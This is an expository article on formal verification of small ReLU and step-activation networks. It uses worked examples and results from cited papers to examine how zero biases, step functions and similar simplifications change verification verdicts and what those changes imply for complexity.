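# Simplifying assumptions in the verification of small neural networks, and how realistic they are

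## What is verified and what gets simplified

Formal verification of a neural network means proving that its output satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set, or finding an input for which it does not. It goes further than testing, which checks the network's output only on a sample of inputs. The set of possible inputs is effectively infinite (Liu, Strong and colleagues, *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, 2019), so a sample leaves most of it unexamined.

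Many verification theorems concern networks simpler than the ones people train and use. These networks may have no biases, step activation functions, very few layers, weights that are random or limited to a few values, or exact arithmetic. How much such a theorem establishes about ordinary networks depends on how the simplification changes the verification question.

### The network and the question

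A feedforward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant called its bias, and applies an activation function to the total. In matrix form, a layer turns a vector x into σ(Wx + b), where W contains the weights, b contains the biases and σ is the activation function. Much verification research uses the ReLU, max(0, z), in the hidden layers and no activation in the output layer. Because the ReLU has two linear pieces, such a network divides its input space into linear regions and computes a single affine function on each.

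The lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) compare two small networks, each with two inputs, three ReLU neurons and one output. In the first, every bias is 0 and every weight is −1, 0 or 1, and a line of algebra shows that it computes max(x₁, x₂). The second has weights such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.13 and an output bias of 0.07. It returns 3.049 for the input (3, 2) and 9.026 for (4, 9), so it resembles an imprecise maximum function, but a few values are not enough to determine how large its error is on other inputs.

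A verification question specifies a network f, a set X of allowed inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs. The property to be verified is that f(x) lies in Y for every x in X. For an image classifier, X might contain every image within a small distance of a given photograph, and Y the outputs that rank the correct label first. The verdict is either that the property holds or that a specific input, called a counterexample, violates it.

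Complexity theorists often ask whether a network can violate a property, instead of whether the property always holds. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, study the reachability problem, which asks whether some allowed input produces an output in a specified set. If that set contains exactly the unacceptable outputs, the answer "no" means that the property holds. Software tools use the same negated form. VNN-LIB, the standard language for writing verification questions, can only express a search for an input that meets certain conditions, so users have to negate their property by hand, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes. The answer "satisfiable" then means that the property fails. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) gives the example of a toy network whose output should be at least 0 for all inputs between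 0 and 1. The input (1, 0) produces a negative output, so the tool answers "satisfiable" and the network is unsafe.

### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property true, and complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether a property is true. Liu and colleagues describe how programs give up completeness for speed. These programs compute a set that contains all the outputs the network can produce, along with some that it cannot. If this set lies inside Y, the property holds. Otherwise, the program cannot determine whether it holds.

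*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) defines a verifier that reports a false counterexample as unsound, whereas Liu and colleagues call it incomplete.

Soundness is difficult to test from outside. When one program claims a proof and no other program finds a counterexample, comparing them doesn't show whether the proof is correct. *SoundnessBench* (2024) therefore provides test questions with counterexamples chosen in advance.

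### Five simplifications and the reasons for them

Five simplifications recur in the literature:

- Zero biases. Every neuron computes a plain weighted sum before its activation. A bias-free ReLU network is positively homogeneous, meaning that f(λx) = λf(x) for every λ ≥ 0.
- Step activations. Each neuron outputs 0 or 1 (or −1 or +1) according to the sign of its total. Binarized networks go further and limit the weights to two values as well.
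- Restricted weights and few layers. The weights come from a short list, or the network has a single hidden layer.
- Random weights. A probability distribution supplies the weights, and no training takes place.
- Exact arithmetic. The analysis treats all values as real numbers, although computers round them.

A hardness result is stronger when it holds for simpler networks, which explains many of the restrictions on weights and layers. Sälzer and Lange first encode logical formulas in networks whose weights and biases are all −1, 0, ½ or 1. Because this exact combination may be unlikely in real applications, they prove the result again for networks that use only the values −c, 0 and d, for any positive c and d.

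Simplifying a network can also make its mathematics tidier. Each positively homogeneous, convex, piecewise linear function corresponds to exactly one polytope (a polygon in any number of dimensions). *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) uses a correspondence of this kind to carry results from networks with one hidden layer to the question of whether one geometric body contains another. Assuming random weights also makes calculation easier, because their distribution is known, whereas no formula describes the weights that training produces.

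Small networks also permit exhaustive checking. Once an analyst fixes which ReLU neurons are on and which are off, the network becomes a linear formula, and linear programming can complete the check. With k ReLU neurons, there are at most 2ᵏ such patterns. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) uses geometry to shorten the search for networks with three inputs and one hidden layer of 32 ReLU neurons. The maximum over a box must occur where three planes meet, and each plane is either a face of the box or a plane on which a neuron switches. That leaves 8,436 triples of planes, few enough to check individually.

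The assumption of exact arithmetic is often unstated. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) observe in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that networks run in floating-point arithmetic, while many solvers treat them as functions of real numbers. The new version of the query language still allows this simplification but makes it explicit. A user who writes the type "real" in a query accepts that the verdict may be wrong for the network as it runs.

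### One network and two simplified versions

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is large enough to show what a simplification can do to a verdict. The original network is

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Its only non-zero bias is the −1 in the first neuron. Setting that bias to zero gives

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Keeping the bias and replacing each ReLU with a step gives

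h(x₁, x₂) = step(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − step(x₁ − x₂),

where step(z) is 1 for positive z and 0 otherwise. The notation [0,1]² stands for the square in which both inputs lie between 0 and 1.

| Property | Original f | Bias-free g | Step version h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output ≤ 1 on [0,1]² | holds | violated: g(1, 1) = 2 | holds |
| Output ≥ 0 on [0,1]² | violated: f(½, 0) = −½ | holds | violated: h(½, 0) = −1 |
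| Output ≤ 1 on [0,2]² | violated: f(2, 2) = 3 | violated: g(2, 2) = 4 | holds |

The first property holds for f because x₁ + x₂ − 1 is at most 1 on the unit square and the second ReLU can only lower the output. It holds for h on any input set because the difference of two numbers that are each 0 or 1 cannot exceed 1. The network without the bias, g, violates the property at (1, 1), where it outputs 2 and f outputs 1.

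For the second property, the error is the opposite: f violates the property, but the bias-free network g satisfies it. At (½, 0), the first neuron of f is off and the second contributes −½, so f is negative there. g is never negative on the square, because its output is 2x₂ where x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ where x₁ < x₂. An engineer who verified g in place of f would wrongly conclude from a valid proof about g that the property holds for f.

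On the larger square, f violates the property but the step version does not, because its output stays at 1 however large the inputs become, while f rises to 3. The step version can also violate a property that f satisfies. The property "output ≥ −¾ on [0,½]²" holds for f, because its first neuron is off throughout that square and its second contributes at least −½. The same property fails for h, again at (½, 0).

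A simplified network can violate the same property as the original but have different counterexamples. Both f and g violate the third property, but (1, 1) is a counterexample for g and not for f. Running a counterexample through the original network exposes this error. A proof provides no input to test this way, so a proof about g or h establishes nothing about f without further argument, such as a bound on how far the two networks' outputs can differ on the input set.

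The example also shows the difference between sound and complete verifiers. Interval arithmetic, a simple sound method, tracks only the lowest and highest value each neuron might take. For f on the unit square, both hidden neurons output between 0 and 1, so their difference lies between −1 and 1, which proves the first property. For g, the ranges are 0 to 2 and 0 to 1, so the difference lies between −1 and 2. This range includes negative values, so interval arithmetic cannot prove the true property g ≥ 0. The range is too wide because the method does not account for both neurons depending on the same inputs. A complete verifier can prove the property by splitting the square along x₁ = x₂ and repeating the two-case argument above.

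### Which theorems carry over

The verdicts on f and g needed separate arguments, although both are ReLU networks of the same shape. Theorems about whole classes of networks can carry over to other classes. A hardness result for one class also applies to any larger class that contains it, while an algorithm that works for every network in a class also works for any smaller class within it.

If verification is hard for one class of networks, it is also hard for any larger class that contains it, because a fast algorithm for the larger class would also work on the smaller one. For example, hardness for ReLU networks without biases implies hardness for ReLU networks in general. Sälzer and Lange prove that reachability is NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, so it is also NP-hard for the class of networks with any number of layers and outputs. (A fast algorithm for an NP-hard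 problem would give fast algorithms for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.) Froese and colleagues use the same reasoning to extend their lower bounds on running time from special cases to verification in general.

An algorithm for a general class of networks also works on any restricted class within it. Sälzer and Lange show that reachability takes polynomial time when the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit, and their method applies unchanged to bias-free networks within that limit. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) studies networks with one input and at most four neurons per layer. Proving hardness for this narrow class required a new construction, but the matching upper bound, that every violation has a short certificate, came directly from the unrestricted problem.

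A fast algorithm for bias-free networks might not work for networks with biases, and a problem that is hard for networks with biases may be easy without them. A problem that is hard for two classes of networks may also be easy for networks that belong to both. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) cites one hardness proof for networks with a single hidden layer and more outputs than inputs, and another for networks with a single output and any number of hidden layers. Neither proof covers networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, so that case needed a separate proof.

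A class of verification problems has to be defined by its properties as well as its networks. When Sälzer and Lange remove 0 from their list of permitted weights and biases, leaving only −c and c, they compensate by adding equations between pairs of inputs to the input specification. Their earlier proofs needed only a separate limit on each input.

ReLU networks with zero biases, restricted weights or few layers are subclasses of the ReLU networks, so the rule applies to them directly. Networks with step activations are not a subclass, because a ReLU network computes a continuous function and a step network generally computes a discontinuous one. Transferring a theorem between the two requires rebuilding each network of one kind from neurons of the other. Assuming exact arithmetic changes the function that every network computes, rather than selecting a subclass. A theorem about random weights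 usually covers most networks under one distribution, but trained networks may all be among the exceptions.

Neither direction of the rule gives information about typical trained networks. A hardness theorem guarantees that difficult cases exist, but training may never produce them. Soltanalian examined whether these cases depend on delicately balanced weights that a little noise would upset. Soltanalian proved that, even after random noise of size 2⁻¹¹ is added to every weight and bias, no sound and complete verifier runs in polynomial time on average for every starting network, unless fast randomized algorithms exist for all of NP. The noise is small compared with the weights in the construction, most of which are between ⅓ and 1 in size. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are usually hard to verify. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) reports that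 verification is NP-hard in general, but that recent verifiers handle much larger problems than their predecessors.

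## Setting all biases to zero

Removing one constant from f, the network in the opening example, changed two of its three verdicts. The resulting bias-free network, g, also has a regular structure that f lacks. Many theorems about bias-free networks depend on this structure, so how widely they apply depends on which trained networks have it.

### Scaling the input scales the output

For any λ ≥ 0, max(0, λz) equals λ max(0, z), and W(λx) equals λWx. Multiplying the input to a layer without biases by λ therefore multiplies its output by λ. The same holds for a whole network of such layers, a property called positive homogeneity. A layer with biases doesn't scale this way, because W(λx) + b differs from λ(Wx + b) unless λ = 1 or b = 0. In the example, doubling the input (1, 1) doubles g from 2 to 4 but raises f from 1 to 3.

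Geng, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias*, check the same identity for the other parts of an image classifier. Convolutions, max pooling and average pooling all preserve the factor λ. Skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, also preserve it if the block does.

Setting λ = 0 gives f(0) = 0, so a bias-free network outputs zero at the zero input whatever its weights are. A property that requires an output of at least 0.1 at that input is therefore false for every such network. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) mentions this fixed output as a possible drawback of removing biases.

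Homogeneity also changes the shape of the linear regions. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron switches on or off along a hyperplane (a line for two inputs, a plane for three). Without biases, all these hyperplanes pass through the origin, so multiplying an input by a positive number never moves it across one. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, prove that in bias-free networks of any depth, the inputs that share an on/off pattern form a convex cone with its tip at the origin. These networks therefore have no bounded linear regions.

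A classifier chooses the label with the largest output. Dimming an image multiplies all of a bias-free classifier's outputs by the same positive number, which leaves their order unchanged, so the dimmed copy gets the same label. The classifier's confidence can change, because the softmax function that turns outputs into probabilities depends on their size. Because rescaling preserves the label, a proof that covers all images near a photograph also covers every rescaled copy of those images. Likewise, rescaling one counterexample gives a ray of counterexamples.

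If an image is completely black, with every pixel zero, a classifier without biases outputs zero for every label, so all labels receive equal probability. Geng and colleagues describe this as a form of fairness. It also means the classifier cannot learn to assign black images to a class of their own.

Geng and colleagues also attribute to zero biases the guarantee that if two images have the same label and the same on/off pattern, every mixture of the two has that label. This guarantee also holds with nonzero biases. Hanin and Rolnick prove that the inputs with a given pattern form a convex set in any ReLU network, and the outputs are affine on that set, so a label that ranks first at both ends of a line segment ranks first along all of it. The guarantee rarely applies to accurate networks. Geng and colleagues easily found suitable pairs of images for networks of 30 neurons, which were about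 30% accurate on two standard image datasets, but found none for networks above 90% accuracy.

### Checking rays

If the network is linear on a cone and its output is never positive on the rays that form the cone's edges, then its output is never positive anywhere on the cone, because every point of the cone is a sum of points on those rays. Checking whether the output is positive for any possible input therefore takes only one evaluation per ray.

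The network g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has two switching lines, x₁ + x₂ = 0 and x₁ = x₂. They divide the plane into four cones, with four rays as edges:

| Ray through | First neuron | Second neuron | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

So g takes both positive and negative values. The four numbers determine g everywhere. For example, (3, 1) = 2 × (1, 1) + (1, −1), so g(3, 1) = 2 × 2 − 2 = 2.

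The same method proves one of the verdicts from the opening table, that g ≥ 0 on the square [0,1]². The square lies in the quadrant where both inputs are non-negative. The rays to check there pass through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), where g equals 0, 2 and 1. None of these values is negative, so g is non-negative on the whole quadrant. The property "output ≤ 1 on [0,1]²" needs more work, because the answer depends on how far the square extends along each ray.

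Homogeneity helps much less for a small box around a photograph. Scaling an input by a positive factor does not change the sign of the difference between two labels' scores, so the analyst can ignore distance from the origin, which removes one dimension. But an image has hundreds or thousands of other dimensions, and the analyst still has to deal with every switching hyperplane that crosses the box.

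Setting all biases to zero simplifies verification most when the network has a single input. A bias-free network is then linear on each side of zero, whatever its depth, so evaluating it at 1 and −1 determines it completely. Froese and colleagues show that if biases are allowed and the number of layers is unrestricted, deciding whether a single-input network's output is ever positive is NP-hard.

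Some questions have the same answer with and without biases. Froese and colleagues use the fact that a ReLU network is surjective, meaning that it takes every real value, exactly when its bias-free version is. The biases can shift the output only by a limited amount, while a bias-free network grows without limit in absolute value along any ray from the origin where it is not zero. If the bias-free version takes both signs, the original network is therefore unbounded above and below and, being continuous, takes every real value. If the bias-free version is never negative, the original is bounded below, and if it is never positive, the original is bounded above, so in either case the original is not surjective. Since g takes the values 2 and −2, f must be surjective, even though verification on the unit square gave different results for f and g.

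### Counting the regions

Many exact verification methods examine linear regions one at a time, so the number of regions matters. Hanin and Rolnick give the classical count for one hidden layer of n neurons with biases and d inputs, when the hyperplanes are in general position:

R(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. Without biases, all the hyperplanes meet at the origin, and the count is

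R₀(n, d) = 2 [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)].

The second formula follows from the first. For any one neuron with weights w, the hyperplane w·x = 0 separates the cones where w·x is positive from those where it is negative. The flat slice w·x = 1 meets each cone on the positive side in exactly one region. The slice has d − 1 dimensions, and the other n − 1 hyperplanes cross it in general position, as if their neurons had biases, so the positive side contains R(n−1, d−1) cones. The negative side is its mirror image, which gives the factor of 2.

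With ten neurons and two inputs, the slice is a line, and nine points divide it into ten intervals. This gives 20 regions in total, compared with 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 when the neurons have biases.

| Neurons | Inputs | Regions with biases | Regions without biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 56 | 20 |
| 32 | 3 | 5,489 | 994 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

The second row has the dimensions of Soltanalian's example network. When there are many more neurons than inputs, removing the biases divides the number of regions by roughly n/(2d), which is a large reduction for toy problems with two or three inputs. When there are no more neurons than inputs, removing the biases makes no difference, because both formulas give 2ⁿ. A 28 × 28 image has 784 inputs, so a hidden layer of 784 neurons or fewer can have as many regions without biases as with them.

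Hanin and Rolnick prove that setting the biases of a deep network to zero never increases the number of regions. Their argument uses the fact that multiplying the input by c has the same effect on the on/off pattern as dividing every bias by c. Far from the origin, the biases therefore hardly matter, and each cone of the bias-free network corresponds to a different region of the original. The original can also have bounded regions nearer the origin.

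The true difference is expected to be larger than this theorem guarantees. Every cone of a bias-free network reaches the surface of a cube around the origin, so counting regions on the cube's faces, which have one dimension fewer, is enough. Informally, this suggests that the typical number of regions grows like the number of neurons to the power d − 1, compared with the power d for networks with biases.

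### Replacing biases with an extra input

Froese and colleagues describe a standard way to turn any ReLU network into a bias-free one. It adds an input y and replaces each bias b with b·y. Deeper layers need y too, so each hidden layer carries it forward with two extra neurons, using y = ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y). The network f of the opening example becomes

h(x₁, x₂, y) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − y) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

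At y = 1, h equals f, and at y = 0 it equals g. A verifier that accepted only bias-free networks could therefore handle every ReLU network, as long as it let the user fix y at 1, because any result about h would then also be a result about f. Zero biases make verification easier only if the input set can also be rescaled.

The construction can fail when y can take any value. Suppose that f outputs −1 for every input. The new network then outputs −y, which is positive at y = −1, even though f is never positive. When y is positive, h(x, y) = y·f(x/y), which has the same sign as f(x/y), but when y is negative, the output can be unrelated to f. Restricting y to positive values would solve the problem, but Froese and colleagues study whether a network is ever positive across all inputs, which rules out such a restriction.

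An obvious fix is to replace each bias b with b|y|, so that y and −y have the same effect. But computing |y| = ReLU(y) + ReLU(−y) before the first layer would take an extra hidden layer. Froese and colleagues want results for networks with exactly one hidden layer, so they replace biases in the first layer with b·y and all later ones with b|y|. The constant network −1 then becomes −|y|, which is never positive.

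Removing biases by adding an input y does not work for every network. The function f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 1) is never positive, because ReLU(x + 1) is always at least as large as ReLU(x). Replacing the bias 1 with y gives ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + y), which can be positive. For example, it equals 1 at x = 1, y = −1.

An auxiliary lemma gives a condition that rules this out. Let z = W₁x + b₁ be the first layer's totals at the point (x, 1), before the ReLU. At (−x, −1), the totals are −z. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, the next layer's totals differ between the two points by W₂z, where W₂ contains that layer's weights. If W₂(W₁x + b₁) = 0, these totals are equal, and so are those in later layers, because |y| is 1 at both points. Therefore h(−x, −1) = h(x, 1). When the condition holds for every x, negative values of y only repeat outputs that f already produces.

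In the failed example, W₂(W₁x + b₁) is x − (x + 1) = −1, so the lemma does not apply. Froese and colleagues build their networks from narrow spikes, for which the condition does hold. One such spike is

t(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(4x − 4) + ReLU(2x − 3),

which rises from 0 at x = ½ to 1 at x = 1 and returns to 0 at x = 3/2. Without the ReLUs, the sum is (2x − 1) − (4x − 4) + (2x − 3) = 0, as the lemma requires.

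In the remaining case, y = 0, the spike becomes ReLU(2x) − ReLU(4x) + ReLU(2x), which is 0 for every x. The new network can therefore have a positive output only when y is non-zero. Dividing the whole input by |y| moves it to y = 1 or y = −1 without changing the sign of the output, and the lemma then gives an input at which the original network is positive. Froese and colleagues use this argument to extend their hardness theorems to bias-free networks with one additional input variable.

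Hardness results for bias-free networks carry over automatically to networks with biases in verification, but not in training, where the training procedure can choose the biases. Manurangsi and Reichman (2018), in *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)*, assume zero biases to simplify their proofs that training one or two ReLU neurons is NP-hard. They then show that allowing biases does not make the problem easy. In one proof, they add training examples that require ReLU(v + b) = 1 and ReLU(2v + b) = 2, where v is an extra weight and b is the bias, so an exact fit is possible only with v = 1 and b = 0. Because that proof concerns approximate fits, they must also show that a small training error leaves the bias close to zero.

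### When symmetry answers the question

Without biases, some questions have the same answer for every choice of weights. The tanh function is odd, meaning tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so a tanh network f without biases is also odd, with f(−x) = −f(x). If the input distribution is symmetric about zero, the outputs at x and −x cancel and the mean output is exactly zero. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) omits biases in its main experiments on ReLU networks but adds random biases in its tanh tests, because the estimation problem would otherwise be trivial.

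Setting all biases to zero also makes some verification questions equivalent. On an input set that is symmetric about zero, a bias-free tanh network can exceed a limit c exactly when it can fall below −c, so proving the upper bound c also proves the lower bound −c. A benchmark of such networks that treated the two bounds as separate problems would count each problem twice.

A bias-free ReLU network with one hidden layer and no activation at the output computes a linear function plus an even one (a function with the same value at x and −x), because ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2. The only odd functions it can compute are therefore linear. Results about such networks may reflect this restriction, which a second hidden layer removes.

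### What removing biases costs

Geng and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers, one with biases and one without, and averaged the accuracy over three runs. They also tested the classifiers on images whose pixel values they had multiplied by factors as small as 0.0001.

| Dataset and network | With biases | Without biases | With biases, pixel values × 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits), fully connected | 88.12% | 88.27% | 79.52% |
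| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), convolutional | 89.10% | 89.02% | 24.16% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs), ResNet-18 | 67.62% | 67.33% | 4.16% |
| ImageNet (photographs), ResNet-50 | 75.37% | 73.82% | 47.27% |

On the three smaller datasets, accuracy with and without biases differs by less than 0.3 percentage points. On ImageNet, removing the biases lowers accuracy by 1.55 points. The bias-free network's accuracy stays at 73.82% however much the images are dimmed, as expected for a homogeneous network, while the ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy falls to 0.10% when the images are scaled by a factor of 0.001.

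Other measurements agree with these. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* reports that removing biases only marginally reduces ImageNet top-5 accuracy (how often the correct label is among the five highest-ranked). In *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* (2020), two-layer networks with biases have an error of 1.6% on MNIST and 25% on the photograph dataset CIFAR-10. Bias-free networks of similar size have similar errors, although they provably cannot approximate some functions well. The paper attributes this to a structure in image classification that those functions lack. The MNIST result is useful because the fully connected networks of Geng and colleagues reach only 88% accuracy, which is weak for that dataset.

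These experiments show that people can train good image classifiers without biases, but not that the biases of an ordinary trained network are unimportant. Hanin and Rolnick's scaling identity implies that multiplying the input by 0.1 produces the same label as leaving the input alone and multiplying every additive constant in the network by 10. The last column of the table shows that this change reduces ResNet-18's accuracy from 67.62% to 4.16%, so its constants are far from negligible. The table does not include results for deleting the biases of a trained network, which is a different operation from training a network without them.

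Hanin and Rolnick note that biases commonly start at zero, and that a network with very small random biases is almost homogeneous, with regions that look like cones except very close to the origin. As the biases grow during training, so does the area around the origin that contains bounded regions. A theorem about bias-free networks may therefore describe a network well at the start of training but badly at the end.

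All the accuracy measurements come from image classification, where the label rarely depends on brightness. In other tasks, the correct output depends on the size of the input. For example, a network might have to switch on the heating below 18 degrees, with the temperature as its only input. For positive temperatures, a bias-free network outputs the temperature multiplied by a constant. The output therefore has the same sign at 5 degrees as at 30, and no choice of weights makes it switch at 18. Adding a second input that always equals 1 would solve the problem, but the weight on that input would act as a bias.

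### Networks that have no biases on paper

Batch normalization, a standard component of ResNets, can act as a bias even when the layer before it has none. It subtracts a mean μ from each value, divides by a standard deviation σ, multiplies by a learned factor γ and adds a learned constant β. After training, μ and σ are fixed, so the operation multiplies its input by γ/σ and adds a constant bias of β − γμ/σ. To make their classifiers homogeneous, Geng and colleagues therefore had to remove batch normalization from small networks and replace it in larger ones.

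Many image pipelines subtract an average pixel value μ before the first layer. Since W(x − μ) = Wx − Wμ, this has the same effect as giving that layer a bias of −Wμ. The network is still homogeneous in the shifted input x − μ, but dimming a photograph no longer multiplies that input by a constant.

Many language models, including Meta's original Llama models, have no biases in their linear layers but are still not homogeneous, partly because of normalization. Llama's normalization layers divide a vector by its root-mean-square size, so doubling the vector leaves the result practically unchanged. A block B that follows such a layer inside a skip connection turns x into x + B(x/size(x)). Doubling x doubles the first term but leaves the second practically unchanged, whereas homogeneity would require the whole output to double.

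The activation functions break homogeneity as well. When the input to GELU, a smooth alternative to the ReLU, doubles from 1 to 2, its output rises from about 0.84 to about 1.95, a factor of about 2.3. Llama uses a gated activation, which passes one linear function of the input through a smooth curve and multiplies the result by another linear function of the input. When both linear functions double from 1 to 2, the product rises from about 0.73 to about 3.52, almost a factor of five.

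Some consequences of zero biases still hold after these changes. A feedforward network with GELU activations and no biases outputs zero at the zero input, because GELU(0) = 0. But it has no linear regions, because a smooth activation has no linear pieces, and checking rays is no longer enough to answer questions about all inputs. Scaling an input also has little meaning for a language model, because its inputs are tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The model replaces each token with a stored vector, and doubling that vector does not normally give the vector of any token.

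## Replacing activations with step functions

Setting biases to zero leaves a network's ReLUs in place. Replacing them with steps is a bigger change, because a step keeps only the sign of its input and discards its size. The step version of the opening example is

h(x₁, x₂) = step(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − step(x₁ − x₂),

where step(z) is 1 for positive z and 0 otherwise.

### Constant pieces and jumps

Each neuron of h outputs 0 or 1, so there are four combinations:

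| x₁ + x₂ − 1 | x₁ − x₂ | h |
|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 0 |
| positive | zero or negative | 1 |
| zero or negative | positive | −1 |
| zero or negative | zero or negative | 0 |

The lines x₁ + x₂ = 1 and x₁ = x₂ divide the plane into four cells, and h is constant on each. Only the combination in the second row gives a positive output, so h ≤ 0 holds on an input set exactly when the set contains no point with x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₁ ≤ x₂. The square [0,½]² contains no such point, so the property holds there. The properties "h ≤ 0.01" and "h ≤ 0.99" are equivalent, because h takes no values between 0 and 1.

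Verifying a step network reduces to finding which combinations of signs the first-layer pre-activations can take on the input set. Each combination corresponds to a system of linear inequalities, and linear programming can determine whether the system has a solution in a given box. Deeper layers add no new boundaries, because they depend on the input only through the first layer's zeros and ones. By the counting formula for hyperplanes, ten first-layer neurons with two inputs divide the input space into at most 56 cells, however many layers follow. In a ReLU network, deeper neurons can divide these cells further.

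Because of this difference, deciding whether a single-input network of any depth ever has a positive output is easy for step networks, but NP-hard for ReLU networks with biases. A step network with a single input and n first-layer neurons has at most n switching points. To decide the question, it is enough to evaluate the network at each of these points and once in each of the intervals they separate, which takes at most 2n + 1 evaluations.

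In *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Goyal and Dutta (2026) apply the same idea to images. They cover a rectangle of an image with a single colour c and ask whether any choice of c changes the label. For a fixed rectangle, each first-layer neuron has a total of mc + q, so it switches at c = −q/m. The label can change only at these values, so a computer can check every colour and every position of the rectangle in polynomial time. If each covered pixel can have its own colour, the problem is NP-complete.

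A step network's output is constant inside each cell but can jump at a boundary, however small the change in the input. When x₁ = ½ and x₂ rises from ½ − t to ½ + t, h jumps from −1 to 1 for every small positive t, while the original ReLU network f rises only from −t to t. Every ReLU network has a constant L such that changing the input by a distance r changes the output by at most Lr. Some verification methods rely on such a bound, but a step network whose output changes at a boundary has none.

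### The value at zero

The definition of h sets step(0) = 0, but most research on binarized networks sets sign(0) = +1, which corresponds to step(0) = 1. This choice can change whether a property holds. One example is the property h ≥ 0 on the box where x₁ lies between 0 and ¼ and x₂ lies between ¼ and ½. The first neuron is off throughout the box. Since x₁ never exceeds x₂ there, the second neuron is also off if step(0) = 0, and the property holds. If step(0) = 1, the second neuron is on at the corner (¼, ¼), which makes h = −1 there and violates the property.

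The convention also matters for the occlusion test of Goyal and Dutta. They evaluate the network at every switching value of c and at one value below the smallest. This assumes that a neuron has the same output at its switching value and just above it. With sign(0) = +1, this is true only for neurons whose total increases with c. For example, the neuron sign(−c) switches at c = 0. It outputs +1 at both test values, 0 and −0.1, but −1 for every positive c, so the test as written can miss a change of label. Testing one more value inside each interval fixes this, and the running time remains polynomial.

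With real-valued inputs, ties occur only on the switching hyperplanes, but with inputs of ±1 they are common. A neuron with 100 such inputs, weights of ±1 and no bias has a weighted sum of exactly zero for about 8% of possible input combinations.

*Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks* (Singh, Saeedi and Zhang, 2026) leaves sgn(0) undefined. It first describes a neuron with total s and output y by the constraint sy ≥ 0, which allows either output when s = 0. A proof from this constraint is valid whichever output the real network gives at s = 0, but a counterexample might depend on the other output. The final encoding avoids ties in the hidden layers by requiring each neuron to have 2ᵏ − 1 inputs for some positive whole number k. This number is odd, and an odd number of ±1 terms cannot add up to zero.

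### Imitating a step with ReLUs

Two ReLUs can approximate a step:

s(z) = (ReLU(z + δ) − ReLU(z)) / δ, for some δ > 0.

This function is 0 for z ≤ −δ and 1 for z ≥ 0, so it matches a step with step(0) = 1 at those values. Between −δ and 0 it rises linearly with slope 1/δ, while the true step is still 0. Replacing z with z − δ moves the error to between 0 and δ, which suits the convention step(0) = 0.

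Making δ smaller narrows the window but steepens the slope. With δ = 0.001, the slope is 1,000, and two such layers with a weight of 1 between them can multiply a small change in the input by a million. A verifier can also find false counterexamples inside the window. For example, a single step neuron satisfies the property "the output is 0 or 1", but the approximation violates it at z = −δ/2, where the output is ½. Some window remains for every positive δ, because ReLU networks are continuous and cannot jump from 0 to 1.

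The window doesn't affect the result if no allowed input produces a total inside it. When the inputs, weights and biases are all integers, every total is an integer, and δ = 1 reproduces the step function exactly, because ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z) is 0 when z is a negative integer and 1 when z is 0 or a positive integer. A binarized network with inputs of ±1 and integer biases therefore agrees exactly with a ReLU network on those inputs. This agreement is no longer guaranteed if a verifier allows every input value between −1 and 1, because the totals no longer have to be integers.

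Approximate steps are also useful in proofs about ReLU networks. Froese and Hertrich (2024), in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, build a plateau from four ReLUs:

ReLU(u + 2) − ReLU(u + 1) − ReLU(u − 1) + ReLU(u − 2).

The first two terms approximate a step up between u = −2 and u = −1, and the last two approximate a step down between u = 1 and u = 2. With true step functions, a plateau takes only two neurons and has vertical sides.

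### Steps without biases

The networks of Singh and colleagues have step activations and no biases. Each hidden layer computes sgn(Wx), where every weight is ±1. Multiplying the input by a positive number does not change the sign of any weighted sum, so the output stays the same, whereas the output of a bias-free ReLU network would be multiplied by the same number. Replacing x with −x flips the sign of every weighted sum in the first layer, and therefore in every later layer. As long as no weighted sum is zero, such a network F is odd, meaning F(−x) = −F(x), like a tanh network without biases.

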